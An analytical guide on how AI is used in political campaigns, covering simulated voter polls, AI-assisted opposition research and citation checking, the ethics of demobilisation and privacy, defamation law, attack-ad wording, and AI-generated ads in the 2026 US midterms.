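The fairest test of simulated voters is an election that hasn't happened yet, because a model's training data may include the results of past ones. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 Senate races. The company simulated 1,000 voters per state with a version of GPT-6 and froze its forecasts five weeks before election day. The forecasts' error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. (Both are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to big misses.) The forecasts had the right winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls did in 10.

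The simulation did worse than the polls, but by less than the title suggests. It overestimated Republicans by 5.7 points on average, and the polls by 3.8. Without those leans, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The sample is also small, with only fourteen races that share one national mood. However, even this level of accuracy depended on real surveys, because Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification.

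Campaigns mostly want to know about issues, where simulations do worse. Morris and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 points across their 16 questions. The error was only 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, nearly as good as a real poll of 1,000 people, but it was 8.8 points on making Washington, DC a state. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. In an earlier Verasight test on local zoning rules, a model was wrong about which side was more popular.

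Simulating more people barely helps. Going from 500 to 5,000 cut the error from 6.8 points to 6.7, because all the simulated people come from the same model and share its mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, since the simulated people treated the news as instructions and converged on the same views.

Strategists also want to know which groups care about an issue. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on questions from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gaps between American groups 2.3 times too large, and in half of the cases it misidentified the group that held a view most strongly. A campaign that relied on it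 would often have sent its message to the wrong people. No model predicted individual Americans' answers better than a simple table of what people with similar demographics usually say.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, which they queried in October 2026, was the most extreme. Telling a model to vary its answers mostly made them more random, so the same simulated person, asked twice, answered much less consistently than a real person would. Giving each simulated person a few lasting disagreements with their own party worked better, though errors remained.

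Morris and colleagues found the opposite distortion. Their simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, with errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points, possibly because they predicted party, ideology and past vote separately. That could produce Democrats with conservative views and a history of voting for Trump. The other two teams started from real people's profiles. The overall partisan lean also varies between studies. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) found that all nine model setups tested in 2024 overestimated Harris's favourability, whereas Verasight's 2026 simulation favoured Republicans. A campaign therefore can't apply a standard correction, because it doesn't know which way its vendor's tool is wrong.

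Simulations of voters can be much more accurate when they use more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since updated with 2026 models), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Simulations based only on demographics matched 60.4% of people's survey answers, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). Adding the interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%, which is a good result because the people themselves gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time two weeks later. But a campaign that could interview a thousand voters for two hours each could ask them directly about insulin instead of simulating their answers.

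*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with simulations built from more than 500 survey answers per person. In 19 new studies, these simulations were no more accurate than ones based on demographics alone, although they ranked people slightly better. Their average answer was about as far off as the average from a sample of ten real people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a specially trained model, which got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, though on the kinds of survey it had trained on.

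Simulated voters are therefore a poor way to test the main guess in the insulin plan. The question is new and local, and it concerns undecided people. Verasight's errors were largest among young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. The campaign needs to know whether the message wins over 3 people in 100 or 8, but a simulation can easily be 10 points off on an unfamiliar question. Park and colleagues also found that simulated people tend to react too strongly in experiments, which would make the message look better than it is. Hagner has heard that simulated respondents are less negative than real ones, so the error could go the other way for an attack message.

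A small real poll couldn't settle the question either. If 200 undecided voters saw the message and 200 didn't, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, but the campaign can reduce it by interviewing more people. Simulated voters are probably more useful before the poll, for spotting a confusing question or an objection the writer missed.

### Simulated answers are not a poll

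In March 2026, Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, based on responses from people simulated by Aaru. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reported that the story didn't mention the simulation until the editors added a note. Around the same time, a firm called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 simulated respondents to 373 real ones in a published poll.

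The American Association for Public Opinion Research has since tightened its rules. Its *Code of Ethics* (2026) reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans, and requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases. Its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also lists requirements to report the number of human responses, explain how the artificial ones were made and acknowledge the limitations of AI tools.

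An assistant can follow the same rules in a private memo. It might write, "A simulation predicts 54% support. We interviewed no voters, and simulations have missed by 10 points or more on unfamiliar questions." It shouldn't attach an ordinary margin of error. For 5,000 respondents, the usual formula gives about 1.4 points, but that measures only random sampling error, which isn't the main source of error here.

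These labels matter because poll numbers spread quickly. In August 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a poll as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the firm behind the poll soon admitted the results were fake. Donors and reporters who mistake a simulation for a poll will likewise believe that voters said things they didn't, even though a simulation isn't a fabrication.

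### Advising both sides

The incumbent's manager may ask the same assistant for a plan. Her plan should be different because the incumbent has a lead to protect, but it should be just as careful and frank. Developers' even-handedness scores could miss a difference in care or frankness, but a campaign can check for one by swapping the party labels in a request and seeing whether the assistant still gives the same winning number and the same estimate of the candidate's chances. The tools can also favour a party without anyone intending it. A simulation that leans 5.7 points Republican will show some Democrats losing races they are actually winning, and they may pull their money out.

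Serving both campaigns is acceptable only if neither one's plans reach the other. Plans could leak if a consulting firm runs several clients through one account with a memory feature that carries notes between conversations, or gives an AI agent access to a shared drive. Some providers also train models on users' conversations, depending on the settings. Telling the model to be discreet is weak protection against these risks. The firm needs separate accounts and files for each client, with training switched off. It should also ask simulation vendors what they do with the messages it tests, because those messages would be useful to a rival.

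If the incumbent's manager asks what the challenger will do next, the assistant can reason from public information that the challenger is behind, needs undecided voters and will probably attack the incumbent's insulin vote. It shouldn't use anything the challenger has told it in confidence, or reveal that he is a user. The manager can also ask what the assistant would advise the challenger to do, and the answer may be close to the advice he actually got. Answering doesn't break his confidence, but the possible overlap is a good reason for a campaign not to adopt an assistant's first suggestion unchanged.

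### Plans that rely on lower turnout

The challenger in the example expects to lose by 1,000 votes. If 1,001 of the incumbent's supporters stayed at home, he would win without gaining any votes, so a strategist may well suggest demobilisation.

Ordinary criticism sometimes discourages people from voting. Suppose the incumbent promised to save a local hospital and then voted to close it. Some of her supporters who would never vote for the challenger may decide not to vote at all when they hear this. An assistant should still help the campaign tell them, because the claim is true and concerns her work in office. A rule against discouraging her supporters would make it harder for the people she let down to hold her accountable.

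An assistant should refuse to help with campaign plans that deceive or frighten people. In Alabama's 2017 Senate race, operatives posed online as conservatives to divide Republican voters and help the Democrat, who did not know about it. In 2020, two conservative operatives sent robocalls to Black voters claiming that the police would use mail voters' details to track down people with old warrants. A federal judge later ruled that the calls were illegal intimidation.

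True statements can also be used to scare people away from voting. A reminder that illegal voting is a crime is accurate, but if a campaign sends it only to neighbourhoods that favour its opponent, the likely purpose is to scare eligible people. A useful test is whether the message could still help the campaign if the recipient voted. The hospital story could, because the reader might choose someone else. A false polling date or the warning about illegal voting helps only if the recipient doesn't vote.

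An accurate poll sent to the incumbent's supporters to convince them that voting is pointless also fails this test. Although the poll is true and people are free to stay at home, an assistant that serves both campaigns has a reason to refuse that a consultant doesn't. If both campaigns use the assistant to keep the other side's supporters at home, the gains largely cancel out and fewer people vote, whereas turnout rises if both use it to bring out their own supporters. The assistant should therefore decline when the stated aim is lower turnout, and offer to help with criticism or reminders instead. Often it won't know the aim, because a request to put poll numbers into a text message looks the same whoever receives it.

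## Researching an opponent: gathering, checking and limits

The challenger's plan depends on the insulin vote, so his researcher has to establish what the incumbent did before anyone polls the attack or writes it. AI can speed up every step from her first question to the research book, but it makes different mistakes at each.

### The question and the records

"What has the incumbent done about drug prices?" is a better question than "What can we use against her?" because it sets a limit on the research. The answer can also favour the incumbent, which the campaign would want to know before attacking her. A model asked the second question will tend to supply something damaging, even if there is little to find.

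Most of the material used in opposition research is public. Campaigns & Elections' *10 Ways Local Campaigns Can Harness Opposition Research* lists court files, council minutes, campaign finance reports, financial disclosures, property and business records, and nonprofits' tax forms. It opens with a local candidate who campaigned against all tax increases. Voter records, which show whether someone voted but not how, revealed that he had skipped two referendums on raising taxes, and he lost his primary. The two facts did him little harm until someone compared them. A language model can compare years of speeches and public records in an afternoon.

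AI agents are also good at finding obscure material. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026), agents searched local news archives and government records and built fuller biographies of politicians than Wikipedia has. These biographies included early jobs and minor appointments but had slightly more errors. The paper presents this as a good tradeoff for most research, and it probably is for a political scientist comparing hundreds of careers. It is a worse tradeoff for a campaign, which may build an ad on a single line of one biography.

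Some records aren't online. State and local court files may require a trip to the courthouse, and a model that finds nothing on the web can easily report that nobody has ever sued the incumbent. The file should say which courts the researcher searched and which she didn't. Coverage is also uneven between countries. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of how well agents find little-known facts about politicians, warns that they may under-represent people outside the United States and the English-speaking world.

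### People who share a name

In January 2026, the candidates in American Bridge's published research included Brad Sherman, a Republican running for governor of Iowa. A Democrat with the same name has been a congressman from California since 1997. If an AI system merged the two, it would attribute almost thirty years of Democratic votes to the Iowan, and somebody would notice. The error would be much harder to notice if a candidate shared a name with a private citizen who once went bankrupt.

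*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical figures from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with identical names. Every model got all five pairs wrong when given only the names, but they got nearly all of them right when given evidence such as dates and family ties. A researcher should therefore give the model the opponent's birth date, middle name and past addresses, and accept a record only when at least two of these match. Campaigns & Elections also advises searching for misspellings. This is sensible because clerks mistype names, but it also returns more records about other people.

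Some tools make the user specify which person a name refers to. *mimeo* (2026), a program that collects an expert's public work, checks whether a name could refer to several notable people and, if so, doesn't continue until the user picks one. General assistants vary in whether they ask. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification in 66 of 105 queries about Irish places, while three other models answered without asking and sometimes described places in Ohio instead.

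### Tracing each claim to its original

The researcher next has the model break the records into separate claims, one per line, each with its source. Records are often less definite than the claims people draw from them. Congressional candidates, for example, disclose their assets in ranges, and MuckRock calculated that the candidate Margarita Wilkinson and her husband were worth between $21.1 million and $83.7 million. Saying they were "worth $83.7 million" would be a bad summary, because that figure is only the top of the range.

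Then she opens the original source for each claim she might use. This is tedious, and the links in AI output make it tempting to skip. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from early 2026 or earlier on 130 research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

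The models' sources supported a smaller share of their claims when the models could search more. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar steps) to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%.

This doesn't mean most of the claims were false, because the grader also failed true statements with the wrong link and any claim it was unsure about. The grader was a language model, though the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. Newer models have come out since. Still, a campaign can't use a true claim until someone finds the page that proves it, so a wrong link leaves almost as much work as no link.

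AI models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten models, mostly from 2025, and found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. Giving three models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies cut confirmed dead links to under 1%. Campaigns should use a similar tool, but it only proves that a page exists. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented a rape accusation against her and supplied links to supposed news stories about it.

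Giving the model less to do at once also helps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems that divide the work among several AI agents. Facts and citations can go wrong each time one agent summarizes material for another. In the two systems with stronger models, the coordinating agent mostly made citation errors, while the agents below it were more prone to inventing things. The researcher can avoid these hand-offs by asking one model about one document at a time. If she also has it copy out the exact passage, she can search for that passage in the original.

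### Context, later changes and the opponent's answer

A genuine quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. Suppose the incumbent told a committee, "If we only cared about the drug companies we'd leave prices alone, but we have patients to think about." A model looking for damaging lines may return "we'd leave prices alone". Joe Pounder, a former research director of the Republican National Committee, writes in *From the War Room to AI*, published in Campaigns & Elections, that AI can't yet detect tone, intention or context as well as an experienced researcher. He runs a consulting firm, so he has some business interest in that claim. But watching what came before and after a quotation takes only a couple of minutes, and it also catches errors in automatic transcripts, which can drop a "not" or credit a line to the wrong speaker.

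Outdated facts are harder to catch because the source does contain what the model reports. Campaigns & Elections' *4 Lessons for Researchers from Northam's Scandal* begins by declaring Ralph Northam's political career over, after a racist photograph from his medical school yearbook page surfaced in 2019, while he was governor of Virginia. Northam then served out his term, until January 2022, so a model that relied on the article would get the outcome wrong.

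The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. One in five had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. Assistants have improved since, but archives still hold many articles that were right when published and are now out of date. The researcher needs to look for corrections, appeals and later votes, and put the date of her search in the file. Even a roll call can mislead on its own. The Texas House journal prints statements from members who say they meant to vote the other way, and a program that extracts only the tally will miss those statements.

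Journalists normally ask the subject for a response, but campaigns often don't because the question would warn the opponent. At a minimum, the researcher should look for an explanation the incumbent has already given, perhaps in a floor speech or a newsletter. If she said she opposed the levy on insurers, the researcher should include that in the file. For a serious accusation that public records can't settle, such as an unpaid private debt, the campaign should ask her about it and give her time to answer, because she may have proof that she paid.

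AI can find one paragraph in ten years of an opponent's newsletters, but it may also supply a plausible explanation that she never gave. Any explanation attributed to her needs a source, like everything else in the research file. If there isn't one, the file should say "no explanation found", which doesn't mean that she refused to explain.

### Research files that answer questions

American Bridge's Research Books, which opened to the public in January 2026, shows what AI can do with research files people have already compiled. It began with research on 37 Republican candidates. Users can ask its AI tool a question and get a summary with links to the original articles, videos and public records. Politico's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (January 2026) reports that the tool searches only the group's own database. Campaigns can also connect ChatGPT or Claude to Research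 Books.

American Bridge says that ordinary chatbots hallucinate and misunderstand context, and that it has "fixed that". A closed database does prevent some mistakes, because the tool can't pick up a blog rumour or a stranger's court record unless a researcher has already added it. But the tool can still misread a file or join two unrelated findings, and the launch statement gives no error rate. The database also contains what a Democratic group thought worth collecting about Republicans. If a Republican later voted the other way, American Bridge has little reason to add that vote.

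The group has a legal reason to publish its research. As a super PAC, it can raise unlimited money but can't coordinate directly with candidates, and anyone, including candidates, may use what is on a public website. Publication also lets reporters and the Republicans check the claims. But an error or a private detail is much harder to withdraw once thousands of people can download it.

RivalMind AI, a start-up serving Democrats, builds dossiers on politicians that update automatically whenever someone adds information, according to Higher Ground Labs, which invested in it. A dossier can therefore change after somebody has checked it. New entries should stay marked as unchecked until a person has read the source.

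### Sixteen errors in 400 claims

Suppose the model extracts 400 claims about the incumbent and 4% of them, or 16, are false. The 4% is an assumption, and far more claims could have bad citations. Even at the best rate Onweller and colleagues measured, the cited sources would not support 80 of the 400 claims.

Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the false claims, so that 1.6 get through on average. If each false claim has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, there is an 81% chance that at least one does, and the campaign doesn't know which.

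A false claim that passes the check may not matter if it only gets the year of a degree wrong. But campaigns choose the most damaging claims, and mistakes often make a claim more damaging, as when a model attributes a stranger's criminal record to the incumbent. Suppose the strategist picks the 20 most damaging claims for ads, and 8 of the 16 false ones are among them. If the same check catches 90% of false claims, there is a 57% chance that at least one reaches voters.

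So a person should check all 20 completely: open the original record, confirm that it concerns the right person, read what surrounds it, look for later changes and compare the result with the final wording of the ad. At half an hour each, this takes ten hours. Checking all 400 this way would take 200 hours, more time than most campaigns have. Software can check the other 380 instead, while a person looks at whatever it flags and at a random sample of the rest.

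A second model can do the automated check, provided it reads the original documents. If it reads only the first model's summary, it will approve well-written mistakes and catch far fewer than 90% of the errors.

Consultants had similar rules before AI. The Campaign Workshop's *Why Opposition Research Should Be on Your Campaign "To-Do" List* tells campaigns not to use a claim while "waiting on the proof", and to have the researcher approve how every mailing, poll and TV spot uses the research. It advises campaigns that release a mistaken claim to admit the mistake immediately, apologise and remove the claim from everything.

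### Researching your own candidate

The challenger's campaign should do the same research on him. If he once took money from an insulin manufacturer, the campaign needs to know before it attacks anyone over insulin. The Campaign Workshop points out that candidates forget things, such as a tax lien from 15 years ago, and misjudge which parts of their past look bad.

Northam's response to the yearbook photograph shows what happens when a candidate isn't prepared. He apologised for appearing in it, then said the next day that he wasn't in it. The Campaigns & Elections article on the scandal advises against blaming the researchers without knowing their budget, because thorough research takes a lot of labour. AI lowers the cost of some of that work. A model can go through 15 years of the candidate's own posts overnight, but it wouldn't have found a yearbook that existed only on paper.

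The National Democratic Training Committee's *Self-Research Spreadsheet Template* has a field for how the campaign found each item, which is a good guide to how easily an opponent could find it. Some secrets aren't in any record. In Campaigns & Elections' *Why Your Researcher Needs to Dig Up Dirt on You*, a researcher recommends a confidential interview in which the candidate discloses everything, with a lawyer involved so that attorney-client privilege protects the answers. Nobody should paste those answers into an ordinary chatbot account, because doing so could weaken the privilege and anyone who got into the account would have a finished attack file.

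### What to leave alone

"Everything's fair game," according to Campaigns & Elections' *A lesson in self research*, which gives unpaid taxes and marijuana use in college as examples. The article describes this practice more than it defends it, but one defence is that voters disagree about what matters in a candidate. A researcher who leaves out an affair has decided for voters that marital fidelity is irrelevant to office, and some of them would strongly disagree.

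It makes more sense to require that private information about a candidate be connected to the job, to her use of power or to something she has said publicly than to allow publishing anything voters care about. An affair with a lobbyist whose bills came before her committee has such a connection, while an affair with a neighbour usually doesn't. Some voter cares about almost anything, so the looser standard would also justify publishing the incumbent's therapy notes, and it would give people who value their privacy another reason not to run.

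Relatives didn't choose to run, and The Campaign Workshop advises leaving spouses alone unless there is something "really, seriously egregious". The Campaigns & Elections guide to local research, though, recommends searching property and business records under a partner's name. The two recommendations can be compatible. A legislator can hide a conflict of interest in a company her husband owns, so the search is fair, but the file should include the company and leave out his divorce. The campaign should leave children out altogether. If the challenger wants to cut public school funding and sends his own children to a private school, the incumbent can criticise his choice without naming a child or the school.

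A campaign can fairly ask whether the incumbent lives in her district, and property and voter registration records usually show this. Tracking her phone would show it too, but would also reveal her doctor, her church and her friends. Publishing even a correct address can be dangerous. After a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home in June 2025, investigators found that the suspect had a list of websites that sell personal details. A campaign can state that the incumbent owns a house outside the district without printing the street number.

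GIJN's *Elections Guide for Investigative Reporters* suggests using facial recognition to find old photographs of a candidate with, for example, members of an extremist group. This could reveal something important, but it can also match the wrong face, and it exposes bystanders who were just at the same event. Anthropic's rules forbid this use of facial recognition, along with compiling dossiers to intimidate people.

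Campaigns have also lied to get information. In December 1971, the New York Times described a Republican volunteer infiltrating Edmund Muskie's presidential campaign, in an article that doc.surf's *opposition research* identifies as the paper's first use of that phrase. In 2016 an operative for the conservative group Project Veritas used a false name to get an internship at Democracy Partners, a Democratic consulting firm. A federal jury awarded the firm $120,000 in 2022.

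Some journalists still work undercover because it sometimes exposes wrongdoing that no document records. But a campaign has a much stronger motive than a journalist to edit its findings unfairly, and if infiltration became normal, every campaign would have to suspect its volunteers. AI would also make undercover work easier, since a chatbot could pose as a hundred worried constituents and write to the incumbent's office until somebody replied carelessly. An assistant can instead draft a question that the campaign is willing to send under its own name. Filming the incumbent at a public event is also fine, since she knows people are watching.

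Finally, a campaign can use its research to threaten an opponent. In CN4 Partners' *What you need to know about opposition research*, a researcher named Van Meter would rather find something so damning that a candidate drops out on learning of it than something that destroys the candidate in public. That spares everyone an ugly race. But if the finding is relevant to the office, voters should hear about it, particularly if the candidate might run again. If it isn't relevant, the threat works only through shame. Demanding that someone withdraw in return for silence may also be a crime. An assistant can help a campaign ask an opponent for comment before it publishes a finding, but it shouldn't help write a threat to release the finding unless the opponent withdraws.

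### An old arrest, an illness and a leak

Suppose the police arrested the incumbent for drunk driving in 1998, when she was 22, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The law gives campaigns a lot of room to use the arrest. In *Monitor Patriot Co. v. Roy* (1971), which concerned a newspaper column that called a Senate candidate a former bootlegger, the Supreme Court held that under libel law a charge of criminal conduct is always relevant to a candidate's fitness, however old it is. Voters may reasonably want to know about the arrest, and it bears directly on her message if she now campaigns for tougher drunk-driving sentences.

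But an arrest is only an accusation, and in this case the charge was dropped. A commercial database may list the arrest without the outcome, so an AI summary can wrongly report a conviction. Voters may learn little about a woman of 50 from even a real conviction. The Campaign Workshop recommends ignoring minor matters unless there is a pattern, hypocrisy or something extreme, which seems right for a single arrest. An assistant can include the arrest in the file, noting in the same sentence that the charge was dropped, and should advise against an ad unless something more recent connects the arrest to her work.

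Health is a harder case because it can affect someone's ability to do the job. Suppose the incumbent has missed 40 of this year's 120 votes, and a nurse tells the campaign that the incumbent has Parkinson's disease. The country had good reason to want the truth when the people around Woodrow Wilson hid how ill he was after his stroke in 1919. But a diagnosis doesn't show how well someone works, the nurse had no right to reveal it, and politicians who expect exposure may avoid seeing a doctor.

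The campaign can get most of what voters need to know from the attendance record. Without mentioning a disease, it can publish the 40 missed votes and ask her to explain them. It shouldn't have a model diagnose her from video clips. In 1964 a magazine called *Fact* polled psychiatrists who had never examined Barry Goldwater and reported that 1,189 of them considered him unfit to be president. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

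In 2024, Iranian hackers stole files from Donald Trump's campaign, including a 271-page report the campaign had commissioned on JD Vance's weaknesses while considering him for vice president. Several large newspapers received the report and chose not to publish it, but the journalist Ken Klippenstein published it.

Ignoring a leaked document protects nobody once it is public. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that a radio host was not liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter, because he had played no part in recording it. But using stolen files rewards the thief, who decides what to release and can add forgeries. Leaks also expose bystanders, as when WikiLeaks published Democratic emails in 2016 that included donors' Social Security numbers.

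A reasonable compromise is to use facts about public conduct that news organisations have verified, and to cite the original record where there is one. Much of the Vance file came from public sources, so an opponent could quote his old interviews without using the file. The campaign shouldn't load a stolen archive into an AI system to search for more material, since the system would process every private message within hours. This leaves journalists to decide what to publish. They may miss something, but they have less to gain than the opponent does from quoting an email unfairly.

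### Defamation and who the subject is

A campaign that publishes a false and damaging statement of fact about someone risks a defamation suit. Blaming the software is unlikely to help, because a person who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the one who made it. Under the *Sullivan* rule, which *Monitor Patriot* extended from public officials to candidates, the plaintiff must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood. Recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts about whether the statement is true, so failing to check it isn't enough by itself.

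Deliberately failing to check a claim can be evidence of actual malice in a libel suit. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper had accused a candidate for local judge of dirty tricks without interviewing a key witness or listening to a tape that could have disproved the story. The Supreme Court upheld his award of $200,000. If an assistant warns that it can't find the original source of a claim and the campaign runs the claim anyway, the chat log would be useful evidence for the other side's lawyer, and an instruction to the assistant to stop giving warnings would look even worse.

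American law treats a senator and a first-time school board candidate much the same here, but the senator has staff who can answer an attack within the hour and a long record for voters to weigh it against. The school board candidate may have a job, two children and no spokesperson, and a false claim could be the only thing most of her neighbours ever read about her. There is also less about her online, so a larger share of what a model finds when searching for her will be about other people.

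A private donor isn't asking for votes, and in most states can win a libel suit by showing only that the campaign was careless. An unchecked AI claim about a donor is therefore riskier than one about the opposing candidate.

| | Senator | First-time school board candidate | Private donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of research | Votes, use of office, public statements | Statements about schools, business with the district | The donation and anything sought in return |
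| Finances | Full disclosures, possible conflicts of interest | Conflicts involving the district, serious unpaid taxes | Only what bears on the donation |
| Old conviction | Relevant if serious, repeated or hypocritical | Relevant if it concerns children or public money | Leave out unless it concerns the donation |
| Chance to answer | Through the press office | Direct contact and a few days | Direct contact before naming the person |
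| Fault to prove in a US libel case | Knowledge or recklessness | Knowledge or recklessness | Usually negligence |

A $250 donation does little more than show support for a candidate, as a yard sign would, but a donor who gives $2 million while bidding for a state contract is trying to influence the government, and voters should hear about it.

Research on private people and groups can also reach officials with the power to investigate them. Politico's *An ‘intel operation’ against liberal nonprofits* (2026) reports that the conservative Capital Research Center has supplied Republicans with research on liberal nonprofits, which the Trump administration has been targeting. The center's president says it isn't responsible for what the administration chooses to do. Researchers can't control every reader, and some nonprofits may deserve investigation. But if a client of either party says it wants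 a list of small donors so that officials can make trouble for them, the purpose is clear from the request, whether a person or an AI assistant does the research.

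## Writing attack messages and using synthetic media

After a researcher checks a finding, a writer turns it into a sentence or a short video. The message often becomes inaccurate at this stage through small edits that each look reasonable.

In another invented example, the incumbent voted in May 2024 for a state budget that cut grants for school buses from $50 million to $46 million. The same budget raised total school aid, including buses, from $1 billion to $1.03 billion. The research file contains all of this, but the strategist tells the writer only that she "voted to cut school bus money". The writer thinks buses sound minor and changes this to "voted to cut school money". A language model then produces twenty variants, including several with "slashed" or "gutted" and one that adds "she doesn't care how your kids get to class". The campaign keeps the variant that gets the most clicks,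 which probably isn't the mildest.

The strategist's summary described the incumbent's vote for a whole budget as a vote for one part of it. That is common in political ads and only slightly unfair. If she had also voted down an amendment to restore the bus money, it would be perfectly fair. The writer's edit was worse, because total school money went up. The model then added an unresearched claim about what she cares about, though nobody involved set out to mislead voters.

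### Four versions of the bus vote

| Version | Text | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | "The budget she voted for raised school aid by 3% but cut school buses by 8%. Extra aid doesn't help a child who can't get to school." | Write it |
| One-sided but accurate | "She voted for a budget that cut school bus funding by 8%." | Write it, and tell the campaign how she will probably answer |
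| Misleading by omission | "She voted for a budget that cut $4 million in school funding." | Decline this wording and offer the one above |
| False | "She voted to end school buses." | Decline, and say what the record shows |

Campaigns will mostly ask for the second version, and an assistant shouldn't add the incumbent's defence to it, since she can tell voters about the 3% herself. But the campaign may want the fair version for a leaflet or a debate, where there is more room. In a 1999 review of persuasion experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise and rebut the other side's argument persuade slightly better than messages that ignore it.

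The third version is the hardest to judge. A campaign lawyer could defend it because the budget did cut $4 million from one kind of school funding, but most readers will conclude that schools got less money, when they got $30 million more. An assistant that has seen only the strategist's summary should ask whether total school funding fell. If the campaign says it rose but still wants the line, the assistant should refuse to write it.

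People sometimes ask for the false version in good faith, perhaps because they saw it in a neighbour's post. The assistant can explain that the budget cut bus funding by 8% and offer to write about that. Words like "slashed" are harder to judge, but keeping the 8% in the sentence lets readers decide whether the word is fair.

False images can make an accurate message misleading. Suppose the campaign runs the accurate second version over a realistic AI video of the incumbent laughing as a bus leaves a child behind. Every word is true, but the video shows something she never did. Until recently, a campaign would have needed actors and a film crew to make that scene. It can now use synthetic media, which is images, audio or video that AI makes or alters. American campaigns used a lot of it in 2026.

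### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Most of the figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. Its first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million of spending by late May on ads made or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at just under $80 million, for 164 ads, by early September. The next count, in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), was $137 million.

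That count covers 220 ads through 11 October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republican campaigns and allied groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Democrats paid for 12% of the ads. The rest came from independents and groups advertising on supposedly nonpartisan issues.

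Some outlets gave a figure of $120 million instead. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) makes clear that this is the Republican part of the same $137 million, and 88% of $137 million is about $120 million. Adding the two figures would therefore count the Republican part twice.

In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) attributes the latest figure, $187 million, to the fact-checking institute Poynter. Deck also says Republicans account for 90% of the ads, but that is probably their share of the spending. For their share of the ads to rise from 81% to 90% in a month, Republicans would have needed to release about 200 more ads while nobody else released any.

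These totals are the cost of showing the ads, and they include ads whose only AI content is a stock shot of a handshake, so campaigns did not spend $187 million on deepfakes. The researchers find ads by following news stories, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visibly artificial footage, so they surely miss subtle uses. If Democrats use AI more discreetly, the count will exaggerate the gap between the parties, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Republicans had about 58% of the spending in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, far below their 88% share of AI ad spending.

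Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads because their leaders support the technology. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes Democrats as avoiding such ads and using the Republican ones as evidence that Republicans can't be trusted. Not all Democrats avoid them, though. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely AI-generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, beats Donald Trump in a boxing ring.

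### Words that Jon Ossoff never said

In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. The fake Ossoff says that he just voted to keep the government shut down, and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram."

Ossoff had voted against Republican bills to fund the government during that autumn's shutdown, and Collins could have argued that those votes hurt Georgia's farmers. Instead, the ad fabricated a confession by Ossoff that he didn't know or care.

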